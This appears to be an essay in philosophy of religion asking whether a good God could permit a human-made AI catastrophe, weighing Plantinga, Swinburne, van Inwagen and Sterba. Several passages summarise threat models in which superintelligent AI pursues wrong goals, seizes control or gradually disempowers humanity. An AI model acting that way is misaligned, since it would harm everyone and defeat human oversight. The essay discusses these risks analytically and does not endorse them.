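# The problem of evil and a human-made AI catastrophe

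## The problem of evil and a catastrophe of human making

The problem of evil is the challenge that evil poses to belief in a God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. Philosophers mostly discuss it in relation to evils that have already happened, such as wars and earthquakes. A catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence would raise it in a less familiar form. Suppose human beings built AI systems that killed everyone or permanently took control of the future away from humanity. Could such a God have permitted that, and on what grounds? In this debate, permitting something means not preventing it when one could, which is different from causing it. Very few people have written on this exact question. Most of the arguments come from philosophers writing about evil in general, who did not apply them to AI.

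### Mackie's triad

The modern discussion starts from three propositions that the philosopher Mackie (1955) stated in *Evil and Omnipotence*: God is omnipotent (all-powerful), God is wholly good, and evil exists. Any two of them seem to rule out the third, yet most theologians want to keep all three.

The three claims do not contradict each other as they stand, and Mackie knew this. He added two principles, that a good being always removes evil as far as it can and that nothing limits what an omnipotent being can do. It follows that a good and omnipotent being would remove evil completely, so if any evil exists, there is no such being. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Problem of Evil* adds God's knowledge to the list, because a good and powerful God who did not know about an evil might not remove it.

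Mackie granted that anyone willing to drop one of the propositions has solved the problem. Rabbi Harold Kushner did so by denying that God is all-powerful. Kushner's God feels our pain but cannot stop it. This answer seems less helpful for an AI catastrophe than for most evils. *The Problem of Evil*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that even a moderately powerful being could prevent many of the evils we see. A catastrophe that depended on a handful of laboratories might well be one of those, since a few changed minds or a well-timed hardware failure could be enough to prevent it.

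Mackie also allowed believers to qualify his second principle by saying that omnipotence need not include the power to do what is logically impossible. Much of the later debate depends on this qualification, because if some great good logically requires evil, or the possibility of evil, then even an omnipotent God cannot have the good without accepting that evil or risk.

Mackie asked in an aside whether an omnipotent being can make things that it cannot afterwards control. Either answer implies a limit on its power, because if it can, it will be unable to control those things once it has made them, and if it can't, it is already unable to make them. Mackie attributed the paradox to the idea of omnipotence, since nobody finds it paradoxical that a human mechanic could build a machine and lose control of it. An AI catastrophe would involve both cases, since people would have been unable to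 control their machines and God would have been unable or unwilling to control the people.

### Contradiction and evidence

Mackie's is a *logical* argument from evil, meaning it claims that God and evil cannot both exist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, statements are consistent as long as they could all be true together, however unlikely that may be. So to rebut Mackie's argument, a believer only has to show that God could have what philosophers call a morally sufficient reason for allowing evil. In the encyclopedia's example, Mrs Jones lets someone hurt her infant daughter, which sounds appalling, but she has such a reason because the pain comes from a polio vaccination.

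Alvin Plantinga proposed the best-known candidate for such a reason in 1974. He argued that creatures with real moral freedom are immensely valuable, and that not even God can both give them that freedom and guarantee that they never misuse it. *Experimental philosophy and the problem of evil* (Church, McAllister and Spiegel, 2025) reports that philosophers broadly found this persuasive, and that defenders of the argument from evil moved to weaker versions of it.

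That ground is the *evidential* form, on which evil counts against God's existence without disproving it. William Rowe's version of 1979 is the one philosophers cite most. It has two premises:

1. There is intense suffering that an all-powerful, all-knowing being could have prevented without losing a greater good or allowing something at least as bad.
2. A wholly good being would prevent any suffering of that kind.

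If both premises are true, no being is all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good. To support the first premise, Rowe imagined a fawn that is burned in a forest fire started by lightning and lies in agony for several days before it dies. As far as anyone can see, its suffering serves no purpose. Rowe thought this made disbelief reasonable, though he did not call it a proof.

A good deal therefore rests on how the fawn's case strikes people. In a survey that Church and colleagues describe, only 12.61% of participants shared any level of agreement with Rowe that the suffering was pointless, and a description of what wildfires do for a forest made it seem less pointless still. This is weaker evidence against Rowe than it looks. As Church and colleagues concede, a participant might agree that some good *could* come of the fawn's death while thinking it very unlikely, and that participant does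 not really disagree with Rowe. (Paul Draper's probabilistic version avoids the fawn altogether and asks whether the pattern of pain and pleasure in the world is more to be expected if there is a God or if there is not.)

Rowe's first premise is about intense suffering. A sudden extinction caused by AI might involve rather little of it, and a loss of control to AI that left people comfortable might involve even less. Anyone who wanted to argue against God's existence from those outcomes would have to rewrite the premise to be about what humanity had lost.

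One reply to these arguments is a *defence*, a story in which God and the evil both exist, offered only as possible. Plantinga's argument from freedom is the standard example. A *theodicy* goes further and gives God's actual or likely reasons for allowing the evil. For example, one theodicy is that God allows hardship because people become patient and brave only by struggling against obstacles. A defence is enough to answer Mackie, but probably not Rowe, who already grants that a hidden reason is possible.

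Philosophers also sort evils by their source. *Moral evil* results from the wrongdoing or culpable negligence of responsible agents, as when a cult leader in Waco, Texas, led about eighty-five people to their deaths. *Natural evil* is evil for which no human agent is responsible, such as the suffering of Rowe's fawn. AI is hard to classify this way because a system that acted against its makers' wishes would be neither a human wrongdoer nor a natural force like lightning. One proposal is to add a third category, artificial evil.

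### Two catastrophes and three ways to reach them

A self-inflicted catastrophe, one that comes from technology humans built, could take either of two forms.

The first is extinction. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with methods like those of 2025. It argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that systems far beyond that level will very likely pursue goals of their own, and that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones. Such a system would have the economic, scientific and military abilities to act on its goals.

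The second is permanent disempowerment, a lasting condition in which people survive but no longer control their collective future. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues described how this could happen slowly, without a revolt. They argued that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to take part, and that people lose this leverage as AI takes over more of the roles. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, doubts a sudden takeover but has a related worry. Skorburg argues that present AI agents are too unreliable to seize power, but that most ways of making them reliable involve rebuilding human work around them, and that this rebuilding is the harm to fear.

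Extinction and disempowerment are very different evils. Extinction ends every human life along with whatever those lives might have led to. Disempowered people could still be healthy and entertained. Whether their condition is bad enough to challenge anyone's belief in God depends on how much it matters that people govern themselves. Theists who explain evil by the great value of human freedom will find it hard to say that self-government matters only a little.

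A human-made AI catastrophe could also happen in different ways, with blame ranging from that of mass murder down to perhaps none. Someone might use AI to destroy humanity on purpose. Developers who knew the danger might race ahead anyway, because stopping would hand the lead to a rival. Or careful people might have good grounds to think a system safe, and be wrong. It is not always clear which case applies. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has defended his company's place at the front of the field by arguing that a responsible developer can raise standards across the industry far more effectively from there. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints his reply. If that strategy ended in disaster, people would disagree about whether it was reckless or an honest mistake, because they would disagree about what Amodei had reason to believe.

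### Expert concern in late 2026

People who follow the field closely worry less about today's systems than about how fast the next ones are coming. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that judgment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards or its alignment training.

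That kind of reassurance depends on limits that are moving. In November a second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again found the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, the group member with the earliest forecast had given only even odds of such AI arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. The biggest single piece of evidence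 was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. The forecasters published quickly and say the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions.

Nobody has a good way to get from a forecast of AI capability to a forecast of catastrophe. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, as calling a 10% chance of human extinction within twenty years reasonable, and also as putting the existential threat above 50%. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of this risk "nascent" and notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to seize control. Still, the theological question requires only a catastrophe that could really happen and that people could bring on themselves, not a precise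 probability.

### What is unusual about the case

Most theodicies deal with evils that somebody survives. Mrs Jones's daughter is hurt by the vaccination but later escapes polio, so the child who suffers also benefits. Extinction would leave no later time within human history in which anything could make up for it. After permanent disempowerment, human history would continue, but nobody would be in a position to put things right.

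Mackie lists the goods that believers have traditionally found in the response to suffering: sympathy, heroism, and the gradually successful struggle of doctors and reformers. People might show all of these while trying to avert an AI catastrophe. But if they failed and everyone died, no one would be left to comfort the victims or learn from the failure.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that we can conclude little from the amount of evil in a world without knowing how it is distributed among individuals. A billion units of evil would trouble hardly anyone if they were scattered across trillions of blissful lives, but almost everyone if they all fell on one innocent person. In an AI catastrophe, a small number of engineers, executives and officials would make the important choices, and the results would fall on eight billion people, including infants and people who had never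 heard of the technology.

Finally, a human-made AI catastrophe has not happened. Mackie's third proposition is that evil exists, and a merely possible catastrophe is not an example of existing evil. The question has to be whether a good God could have permitted such a catastrophe if it did happen. Some theologians answered Mackie by saying that evil is something to face and overcome, not merely to discuss. He was right to call that an evasion, because his puzzle was about whether three beliefs are consistent. But a future catastrophe is also a practical problem, and what people expect God to allow could affect how hard they work to prevent it.

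### Six views

Six answers are open to believers and their critics:

- God would permit the catastrophe, because preventing it would mean overriding the freedom that makes human beings morally responsible.
- A good God would have to prevent it, so if it happened, that would show that no such God exists.
- Providence, God's care for the world and government of it, rules it out, and so it will not happen.
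- God foresees it and permits it within a plan that brings good out of it.
- God has withdrawn from history and left its course, including its end, in human hands.
- What justifies it lies beyond history, in a life or a world to come, or else beyond anything human beings are able to know.

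## The view that God would permit it for the sake of human freedom

People who explain evil by human freedom usually have crimes and wars in mind. Their explanation would cover an AI catastrophe only if God had good reason to leave people free to make a choice that could end the species. A case for this would draw mostly on three philosophers, whose arguments have to be stretched to apply to AI. It would start from Plantinga's argument from freedom. Richard Swinburne argued that freedom is worth much more when a great deal depends on it. Peter van Inwagen argued that there is no smallest amount of evil that would serve God's purposes, so any exact limit would be arbitrary.

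### Plantinga on the worlds God cannot make

Plantinga's defence assumes *libertarian* freedom, the freedom to do an act or refrain from it when nothing beforehand determines the choice. This freedom must also be *morally significant*, meaning that a person can do wrong as well as right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who could choose only among good options would deserve no praise for choosing them, just as a robot deserves none for recycling a can when programmed to.

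Mackie asked why God did not make people who always freely choose what is right. Plantinga replied that even an omnipotent God could not give people this kind of freedom and also cause them to choose rightly every time, because that would be a contradiction. A world in which God leaves people's choices alone and they never do wrong is logically possible, but whether it comes about depends partly on them, so God cannot bring it about alone.

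One of Plantinga's examples is a mayor called Curley Smith, who accepts a bribe of $35,000. Plantinga assumed that there is a true answer to whether Curley would have taken $20,000 instead, and that God cannot decide what that answer is. If the answer is yes, then God could not have made a world in which somebody offers Curley $20,000 and he freely turns it down, even though such a world is possible.

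Now suppose that Curley is like this in general. For any possible world in which he is free and never does wrong, if God tried to create that world and left him free, he would do something wrong at some point. Plantinga called this condition *transworld depravity*. He argued that every person God could have created might suffer from it, in which case God could not have created a world with moral good and no moral evil, and this possibility was enough to answer Mackie.

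Transworld depravity does not by itself account for extinction. Someone with it might do nothing worse in a lifetime than steal a pen, and a species that did only such minor wrongs could last for ever. To account for a species-ending act, a defender would have to suppose something like the claim that free people sooner or later destroy themselves in every world God could have made with as much good in it as ours. Plantinga never proposed that. It may well be possible, which is all a defence needs, but it is much harder to believe than his original claim. Everyone has met people who do at least one wrong thing, but nobody has evidence that free people with powerful technology would destroy themselves in whatever circumstances God put them, including on a planet where computer chips were harder to make.

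Plantinga considered the objection that God could have made a world with less evil, even if not one with none. He replied that perhaps God could not have made a world with a better balance of moral good over moral evil than this one has. That reply could apply to any amount of evil, but extinction would end moral good as well as moral evil. Anyone using the reply would therefore have to suppose that if humanity had survived, the overall balance would have been no better, because later generations would have done enough harm to cancel out their good. This makes extinction seem merciful, which is a strange view for someone who values human freedom.

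In his 2003 Gifford Lectures, van Inwagen found two weaknesses in Plantinga's defence. The defence does not address arguments from particular evils, and it relies on transworld depravity, which might be true for all we know but is not very plausible. Both weaknesses matter for an AI catastrophe, which would be a particular evil.

Whether a choice is free also doesn't depend on its results. Suppose some executives know that a system may kill everyone, and they order their staff to switch it on. They have acted freely and wrongly as soon as they give the order, and their choice would be just as free if the cooling then failed and the machines melted. In *Swinburne's response to the problem of evil*, Speaks (2006) gives the general objection that even if God had to let people choose wrongly, God could have made the consequences much less bad. Transworld depravity doesn't answer this objection,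 because it concerns only how people would choose.

### Swinburne on serious responsibility

Swinburne answers that choices are worth far more when they have real effects. In *The Problem of Evil*, a lecture he gave at Münster in 2007, he says that if he could choose whether to give someone a camcorder, but could not hurt them, stunt their growth or limit their education, he would not have much responsibility for them. He compares a God who granted only that much responsibility to a father who asks his elder son to look after the younger one, but says he will be watching and will step in the moment the elder does anything wrong. The elder son could fairly reply that he was not really sharing his father's work. Such a God, Swinburne says, would have kept back "the all-important choice of the kind of world it was to be" and left people to fill in the details.

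An AI catastrophe seems to fit this argument well, because few choices could matter more than whether there will be any human beings in a thousand years. In *The Existence of God*, first published in 1979, Swinburne counts it as a gift that science keeps widening our choices, so that as we learn the fundamental laws of nature, we can decide whether to build atomic bombs, fly rockets to the moon or cure cancer. In *Providence and the Problem of Evil*, Swinburne (1998) says that letting someone have a gun is always a mark of supreme trust, and that if God made this world, he made it with many guns in it.

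Swinburne thinks it would be wrong for God to let people believe they had this responsibility while secretly making sure that nothing went badly wrong, because this would violate what he calls the Principle of Honesty. People's choices would only seem to matter, as if everyone were in a simulator and could never find out. Telling people would not help either, because those who know that someone will always rescue the helpless have less reason to help them, just as a thief has less reason not to steal from a house when he knows that "it's all insured". An AI company that knew God would stop any fatal system could reasonably skip its safety tests.

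Swinburne also asks his readers to compare our world with a milder one, where pain is a tenth as intense and nobody suffers it for more than eight years, but people have only a tenth of the choices and can make only a tenth of the difference. He calls this a toy world, because if you failed to feed the starving there, most of them would get food anyway. He doubts that creating a world where things matter more would make God less than perfectly good.

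Giving some people more responsibility makes harm to others more probable, and he says there is obviously a limit to the moral evil God will allow, though it is not obvious where it lies. His largest examples are the slave trade and the Nazi death camps. Neither threatened humanity's existence, and he does not discuss the destruction of the whole human race in his chapters on responsibility and on God's rights. His argument covers extinction only if extinction meets his own conditions.

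### Whether extinction meets Swinburne's conditions

Swinburne holds that a good God may allow a bad state of affairs if four things are true:

1. God has the right to allow it.
2. Allowing it, or something at least as bad, is the only morally permissible way for God to make some good possible.
3. God does everything else logically possible to bring that good about.
4. Allowing it has a positive expected value, which is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, all added together.

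Swinburne compares God's right to permit suffering to that of a parent, who may let a child suffer somewhat for the child's own good or for someone else's. God may do the same provided that each person's existence is good overall, counting any life after death, and that the bad parts are not too long or too intense. A quick extinction might well meet these conditions, since everyone it killed would have died eventually and God could make up afterwards for the years they lost. It would also prevent future people from being born, but Swinburne remarks in another context that celibate people wrong no one by not having children, since there is no one to wrong. Still, it is suspicious that extinction meets the conditions so easily. The calculation leaves out the biggest loss, the whole human future, because that loss does not happen to anybody in particular.

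On this view, God would be giving humanity responsibility for its own survival. God cannot do that without making it possible for people to fail, though they might choose well and avoid failure. A critic could ask how much of this good would be lost if God guaranteed only that a few thousand people would always survive. Human beings could still kill nearly everyone and wreck every city on earth, so they would still have serious responsibility.

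It is less clear that God would have done everything else needed. Swinburne thinks that people with serious responsibilities need to know what their actions may lead to, or at least be able to find out. We usually find out from experience. We know what smoking does because many people smoked. Nobody can learn about human extinction that way, so the builders of a fatal system would have to rely on theory, argument and lesser accidents. Swinburne could reply that decisions made under uncertainty are the hard ones and show most clearly how committed someone is to doing right, but humanity would still get only one attempt.

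The hardest condition is the one about expected value. Call the value of everything extinction would destroy *L*, the chance that people left free will bring it about *p*, and the value of trusting them with the choice *R*. Swinburne's condition then requires that

*R* > *p* × *L*.

If humanity might otherwise have lasted for millions of years, *L* is enormous. If *p* is 10%, the lower of Hinton's two figures, trusting us would have to be worth more than a tenth of the value of humanity's whole future. Swinburne gives no figures, but a follower of his could answer that *R* grows with *L*, because being responsible for the future of a species is worth more than being responsible for the future of a village. If trusting people with something is always worth a fixed fraction of that thing's value, the size of the future cancels out, and God may trust humanity as long as the chance of its failing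 is smaller than that fraction.

That helps justify the decision to create free people, when the chance of self-destruction might have been small, but it helps less just before a catastrophe. Swinburne believes that even God does not know for certain what free people will do, but that God does know how probable each outcome is. As a catastrophe came closer, *p* would rise towards 1, and the case for stepping in would get stronger. Swinburne can reply that if the father withdraws his trust in the elder son at the crucial moment, he never really trusted him. But most fathers who had promised not to hover would still grab the younger boy if he ran into the road, and few elder sons would resent it.

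Swinburne also relies on what people do after a great evil. The slave trade, he writes, gave later people the choice of campaigning for its abolition and for compensation, or of not bothering. The camps allowed for forgiveness, reform and a determination to prevent any repetition. After extinction, no one would be left to make such choices, and only the good of the free choices that led up to it would remain.

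A theist may be able to explain why God would permit a catastrophe without showing that the value of freedom outweighs the harm. Reitan (2014), in *A Deontological Theodicy?*, argues that Swinburne overlooked the possibility that God has a strict duty that requires allowing an evil. A perfectly good God would then allow the evil even if the world were worse for it overall. Reitan suggests that the duty might involve respecting people's freedom to make choices with real effects. To justify allowing extinction, it would have to be an unusually strong duty. Respect for a man's freedom does not require anyone to stand by while he poisons a reservoir. Swinburne himself says that human beings must fight very hard against evils like the slave trade, and that only God has the right to permit them, so the duty would have to apply to God but not to humans.

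Reitan also observes that if Swinburne is right, God must have a very high tolerance for evil. As far as anyone can tell, people do whatever evil their own powers and the resistance of others allow, up to and including Auschwitz. This is some evidence that God has not set a limit that would prevent evils on that scale. It is not much evidence about extinction, because a limit that applied only when the whole species was at stake would not have been observed yet.

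Permanent disempowerment raises a different problem for Swinburne. People might live comfortably under AI systems that run everything and correct any serious mistake. Their choices would still matter a little, but if they neglected their children or let the poor go hungry, the systems would step in. This is very close to the toy world. God would have allowed one generation so much responsibility that it could deprive every later generation of nearly all of theirs. Swinburne might reply that the power to give responsibility away permanently is itself a very serious power, which is true, but the people born afterwards would never have the chance to use it.

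### Van Inwagen on love, risk and arbitrary limits

van Inwagen (1988), in *The Magnitude, Duration, and Distribution of Evil*, starts from love instead of responsibility. To love someone, in the sense he means, is freely to choose to be united with them. Not even an omnipotent being can make sure that somebody else freely chooses this. So a God who wanted creatures capable of love had to risk their refusing it.

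In van Inwagen's story, a whole generation of human beings turned away from God at some time in the distant past, although they had been warned. They ruined themselves and could not repair the damage on their own, and their descendants inherited it. God responded with a plan to reunite human beings with God, which van Inwagen calls *Atonement*, or "at-one-ment". But God cannot do this without their cooperation. They have to want help, and they won't want it while they think they are managing on their own.

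This is why, in van Inwagen's view, God does not cancel the results of what people do. He retells the parable of the Prodigal Son, who leaves home with his share of the family money and wastes it. In his version, the father secretly hires gamblers to lose to the son and bribes prostitutes to give him their earnings. The son could live this lie for ever and would never think of going home. Van Inwagen thinks God instead lets people see that when they run their own affairs, the result is hideous even by their own standards. His examples include the death camps, the Gulag and, quite possibly, "thermonuclear or ecological catastrophe". An AI catastrophe would easily fit that list, particularly if the people who caused it had seen it coming and could not agree to stop.

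One objection is that God could have made the point with less evil. Van Inwagen replies that this assumes there is a minimum amount of evil that would be enough, and there probably isn't. Suppose that a law fines motorists $25 for illegal parking. A fine of $24.99 would deter them equally well, but that doesn't make the law unjust. If it did, a $24.99 fine would also be unjust, because $24.98 would work as well, and so on down to no fine at all. A ten-year prison sentence is not cruel merely because a sentence one day shorter would have worked. Van Inwagen argues that God likewise had to set some limit on evil, and wherever God set it, slightly less evil would have served as well.

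Van Inwagen does not think this settles the matter, because the argument excuses only small excesses. A $5,000 parking fine would be wrong if a $25 fine would work as well. Similarly, he says it would be unspeakably monstrous for God to use all of actual history if twenty years with a few dozen broken bones would have achieved the same thing.

The difference between extinction and survival looks like a large one. If a catastrophe that killed everybody had instead left one or two survivors, they would have made no difference to the future, because there would be too few of them to have grandchildren. With enough survivors, human history would go on. How many is enough is vague, but there is a definite difference between history going on and ending. Similarly, nobody can justify a parking fine of $25 over one of $24.99, but a law that never punishes illegal parking with death is not arbitrary.

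Some of van Inwagen's other suggestions make this line matter more. He guesses that God may have let the age of evil last so long because he wants the final community of the redeemed to be large and to include people from many periods and cultures. Extinction would stop that community from growing. And if suffering is meant to teach people that they cannot manage without God, a catastrophe would teach this better if it left survivors.

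He could reply in two ways. First, he believes that no catastrophe on earth could end the human species, because every human being has an eternal future. In his view, the age of evil must end at some date, no date is uniquely the right one, and it could end with the death of everyone on earth. For someone who believes this, extinction is still a clear threshold, but it is not the loss of everything.

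His other reply would be about deception. If God always stopped catastrophes while a few thousand people were left, those people would conclude that humanity can go its own way and survive. Van Inwagen thinks that is false, and that God would be responsible for their believing it. This is probably his better reply, but it doesn't rule out a single rescue. He allows that God may sometimes save a man from an avalanche, and objects only to God's *always* doing so. By that standard, God could rescue the species once without deceiving anyone.

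Both replies leave most of the victims with a grievance. Eleonore Stump objected to van Inwagen that it is wrong to let something bad happen to a person, without that person's permission, only to benefit others. He answered that we accept this when a state quarantines someone with a contagious disease, or knocks down a house to make way for an irrigation canal that a region desperately needs. But in these examples other people benefit. If a quarantine killed the whole town, it would be unclear who benefited. For an AI catastrophe that killed everyone, van Inwagen would have to say that the benefit comes in the afterlife.

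### Whether a species can fail its calling

In van Inwagen's story, one generation went wrong together, and everyone since has lived with the results. A Catholic priest working on a doctorate in theology at Durham University applies a similar idea to the future in his article *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*. He posted it on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. The article argues that humanity has had the power to annihilate itself (*potestas annihilationis*) since the first atomic test in July 1945, and it includes unaligned AI among the later forms of that power.

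The Church worked out its doctrines when nobody could imagine such a catastrophe. The priest notes that Thomas Aquinas treated a universe without human beings as an impossible supposition. He thinks theology now has to take the possibility seriously, and he does so by comparing the species to a person. Catholics believe that God calls each person to a vocation, a particular task or way of life, and that people can fail in it. Augustine taught that perseverance is entirely God's gift, but also that anyone who does not persevere fails through his own fault. According to the Catechism, the official summary of Catholic teaching, human freedom includes the power to make choices for ever, "with no turning back". The philosopher Toby Ord has described humanity as an adolescent, just old enough to get into serious trouble. The priest combines these ideas to suggest that perhaps God would let a young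 species waste its calling, as he lets a young believer.

If so, human extinction would be humanity's doing and not God's. The priest warns believers not to assume that Christ would return at the last minute to make sure human history ended properly. In the discussion below the article, he calls his idea "species-level freedom-to fail". He offers it to persuade Christians to do something about the risks, not as a solution to the problem of evil.

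Plantinga and Swinburne appeal to the freedom of individuals, and it is hard to see why the freedom of a few engineers should outweigh everybody else's lives. If humanity as a whole has a calling, God might have a reason to respect its collective freedom to answer. But this requires humanity to be able to answer as a whole, and it has no single mind with which to decide.

One commenter, who was raised Catholic but has left the faith, objected on other grounds. The priest had pointed out that people of profound faith still look both ways before crossing the road, so they already live with the thought that God's care does not rule out disaster. The commenter replied that scripture treats what can happen to a person differently from what can happen to humanity. It teaches that some individuals will be lost, and theologians then try to explain how that could be. But it also teaches that Christ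 will come to judge the living as well as the dead, which seems to mean that some people will still be alive when he returns, and it does not teach that humanity may die out before then. For Christians who read the texts this way, the fact that God permits disasters to befall individuals does not show that he might let the whole species die out.

### The comparison with hell

The free-will account of hell gives Christians a precedent for God letting people ruin themselves irreversibly. On this account, some people finally refuse God, and God lets the refusal stand, but does not shut out anyone who wants to come in. Van Inwagen allows that some may resist Atonement for ever. On Swinburne's account, each bad choice makes the next one easier, and someone who always gives in to bad desires may eventually lose the ability to choose what is good because it is good. God could have let people put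 off becoming good without ever losing the chance, but Swinburne thinks that would have rigged the choice.

Anyone who accepts this should find extinction easier to explain. Van Inwagen says that the death camps and a possible nuclear catastrophe are not the worst features of human life in God's eyes, because they are finite evils, while each of us daily risks an infinite one, the loss of what God made us for. If God will let a person be lost for ever out of respect for freedom, it is hard to see why God would refuse to let a species end on earth when its members might all go on to something better.

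The comparison persuades only people who believe in that kind of hell, and Reitan doesn't believe in it. He thinks Swinburne's theodicy needs everyone to be saved in the end, because God could hardly count as a benefactor to people who suffer for ever. Even a believer who accepts hell might see two important differences.

One difference is how long people have to choose. Swinburne says that God would be good in giving us the terrible choice of corrupting ourselves for ever only if we had a long time to make it, with many opportunities to turn back. He describes damnation as the settled result of a whole life. An AI catastrophe might follow from a few years of hurried decisions by people who never settled on such an outcome and would have been horrified to learn where they were heading. The argument would apply better to a slow loss of control that people had noticed and discussed for decades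 and repeatedly declined to stop.

The other difference is that the damned ruin themselves. Reitan suggests that God may let us do terrible things to one another in this life and yet never let us impose eternal ruin on anyone else. Extinction would be consistent with that limit if God looked after the victims afterwards. But a small number of people would still have done it to everyone, and James Sterba has based an argument against God's existence on what a good God would owe to the victims of other people's freedom. The free-will account of hell cannot justify God's letting these victims die, because it justifies letting people have what they have chosen, and most of the people who died in an AI catastrophe would not have chosen it.

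## The view that a good God would have to prevent it

In *The Irrelevance of the Free Will Defence* (1978), Steven Boër argued that God could have let people choose freely without letting their worst choices succeed. According to Dilley's summary in *Is the Free Will Defence Irrelevant?* (1982), God would use "coincidence miracles" to prevent the evil that people intend, and people would still have free will as long as they could try to carry it out. The cooling failure that melted the executives' machines would count as such a miracle if God had arranged it.

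In *Evil for freedom's sake?* (1993), the philosopher David Lewis imagined God putting Stalin in a playpen, perhaps without Stalin's knowledge, where he could do as much evil as he liked and no harm would come of it. Lewis was an atheist, but he wished free-will theodicy some success. He suggested believers could answer that Stalin's freedom mattered more because the wellbeing of millions depended on it. A Christian might add that this freedom gave Stalin a small share in God's own power, since much that was good lasted only as long as he willed it.

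This answer is hard on the victims. In Lewis's example, a prisoner in the Gulag prays for release, and God refuses because a rescue would make Stalin's choice less significant. Lewis was unsure whether this is monstrous. He also could not explain why keeping a wrongdoer's freedom significant should matter enough to stop God from saving everyone when human rescuers give it no weight at all. An engineer who could shut down a fatal AI system, for example, would not consider whether doing so made the chief executive's choice less significant.

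God might also be able to prevent the choice itself. Plantinga assumed that there is a truth about what Curley Smith would do if someone offered him a smaller bribe. Lewis suggested that a God who knows such truths could leave people free only when they would choose well. This might fail if a man would do evil on the first day he was left free, whichever day that was, because God would only be delaying the evil. AI development could be similar, since a rival company might make the fatal decision a month later. But delaying extinction is worth a great deal to the people who live in the meantime, and God could delay it again.

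### Sterba's three requirements

James Sterba's *Is a Good God Logically Possible?* (2019) develops this kind of complaint into an argument that God does not exist. The argument relies on the Pauline Principle, St Paul's rule that we should never do evil so that good may come of it, which Sterba applies to allowing evil as well as doing it. Reichenbach (2021) reports in *On James Sterba's Refutation of Theistic Arguments to Justify Suffering* that Sterba accepts exceptions for evils that are trivial, easily repaired, or the only way to prevent far greater harm to innocent people. But he thinks we need these exceptions only because our power is limited. Unlike a surgeon, an omnipotent being would not have to cut a patient open to remove a tumour.

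One of the three requirements Sterba derives from the principle is to prevent the significant, and especially the horrendous, consequences of immoral actions whenever one can easily do so without violating anyone's rights. God could meet this requirement in an AI catastrophe without interfering with anyone's decisions. If a company freely trained and released a fatal system, God could stop only the killing. This would violate no one's rights, since the company has no right to kill everyone. The requirement covers only immoral actions, so it would not apply if careful people had made an honest mistake, though Sterba's parallel requirement for natural evils might.

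Another requirement is not to allow such consequences simply to give people goods that they would morally prefer not to have. A victim's suffering gives other people a chance to help, for example, but decent people would rather there had been no victim. Researchers who struggled heroically to stop a deadly AI system would gladly give up the chance to be heroic if that would save the people they were trying to protect.

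Sterba's remaining requirement concerns goods to which people have no right. God may not let someone become a victim in order to provide such a good when there are countless unobjectionable ways of providing it. Eternal happiness seems to be a good of this kind. If God wants everyone alive to have it, God does not need to let an AI system kill them all in order to provide it.

The argument then runs as follows:

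1. If God existed, God would keep to these requirements.
2. If God kept to them, God would not permit the significant and especially the horrendous consequences of immoral actions.
3. Such consequences happen all around us, and if God exists, they happen with God's permission.
4. So God does not exist.

The third step is about evils that have already happened, so if the argument works, an AI catastrophe would add nothing to it. Anyone who still believes in God after the slave trade and the death camps has already rejected one of Sterba's requirements. To persuade that person, a critic needs a narrower requirement, such as that God prevent the end of humanity when a single unnoticed act would be enough to prevent it. A believer could accept this requirement and still think Sterba asks too much of God.

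### The comparison with a just state

Sterba supports his requirements by comparing God to an ideally just and powerful state. Such a state does not try to stop every wrong, because that would take a police state. It does stop serious assaults, because people should not be free to assault others and should be free from assault themselves. He argues that a God who could easily stop every serious assault should do at least as much.

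Hasker (2020), in *James Sterba's New Argument from Evil*, finds the comparison between God and a state weak. God presumably cares about people's moral and spiritual development, but we do not expect a secular state to care much about it. We would also be unwise to give any government power remotely like God's. Hasker's example is *The Lord of the Rings*, where Gandalf and Galadriel refuse the Ring because its power would eventually corrupt them. These differences matter less when the harm is extinction, because extinction would end moral development, at least on earth, and Hasker accepts that power would not corrupt God.

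Hasker also asks whom Sterba's requirements protect. Suppose a dictator starts a war of conquest and loses it, and an angry mob surrounds his palace. Taken literally, the requirement to prevent horrendous consequences gives him a right to be rescued by anyone who can easily do it. Sterba replies that the dictator has no right to be spared. Hasker answers that a critic then has to show in each case that the victims do have such a right, which makes the requirement much less useful against God. This is a fair point about dictators, but most victims of an AI catastrophe would have had nothing to do with building the system, and many would be small children. If God could save them only by also saving the executives of the company that built it, few people would object.

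### Whether rescue would make people careless

Swinburne objected that a milder world would be a toy world, where little depended on what people did. Sterba thinks this overlooks a middle way, which he calls limited intervention. In his example, a bystander sees someone abducting a child. If the bystander tries to help, God makes sure the attempt succeeds. If the bystander does nothing, God arranges for the police to stop the car, perhaps for a broken tail light, and the child comes home somewhat traumatised but otherwise unharmed. The bystander's choice still makes a difference. In the AI case, God might let a system empty a few million bank accounts before it failed, but only if governments had neglected to stop it.

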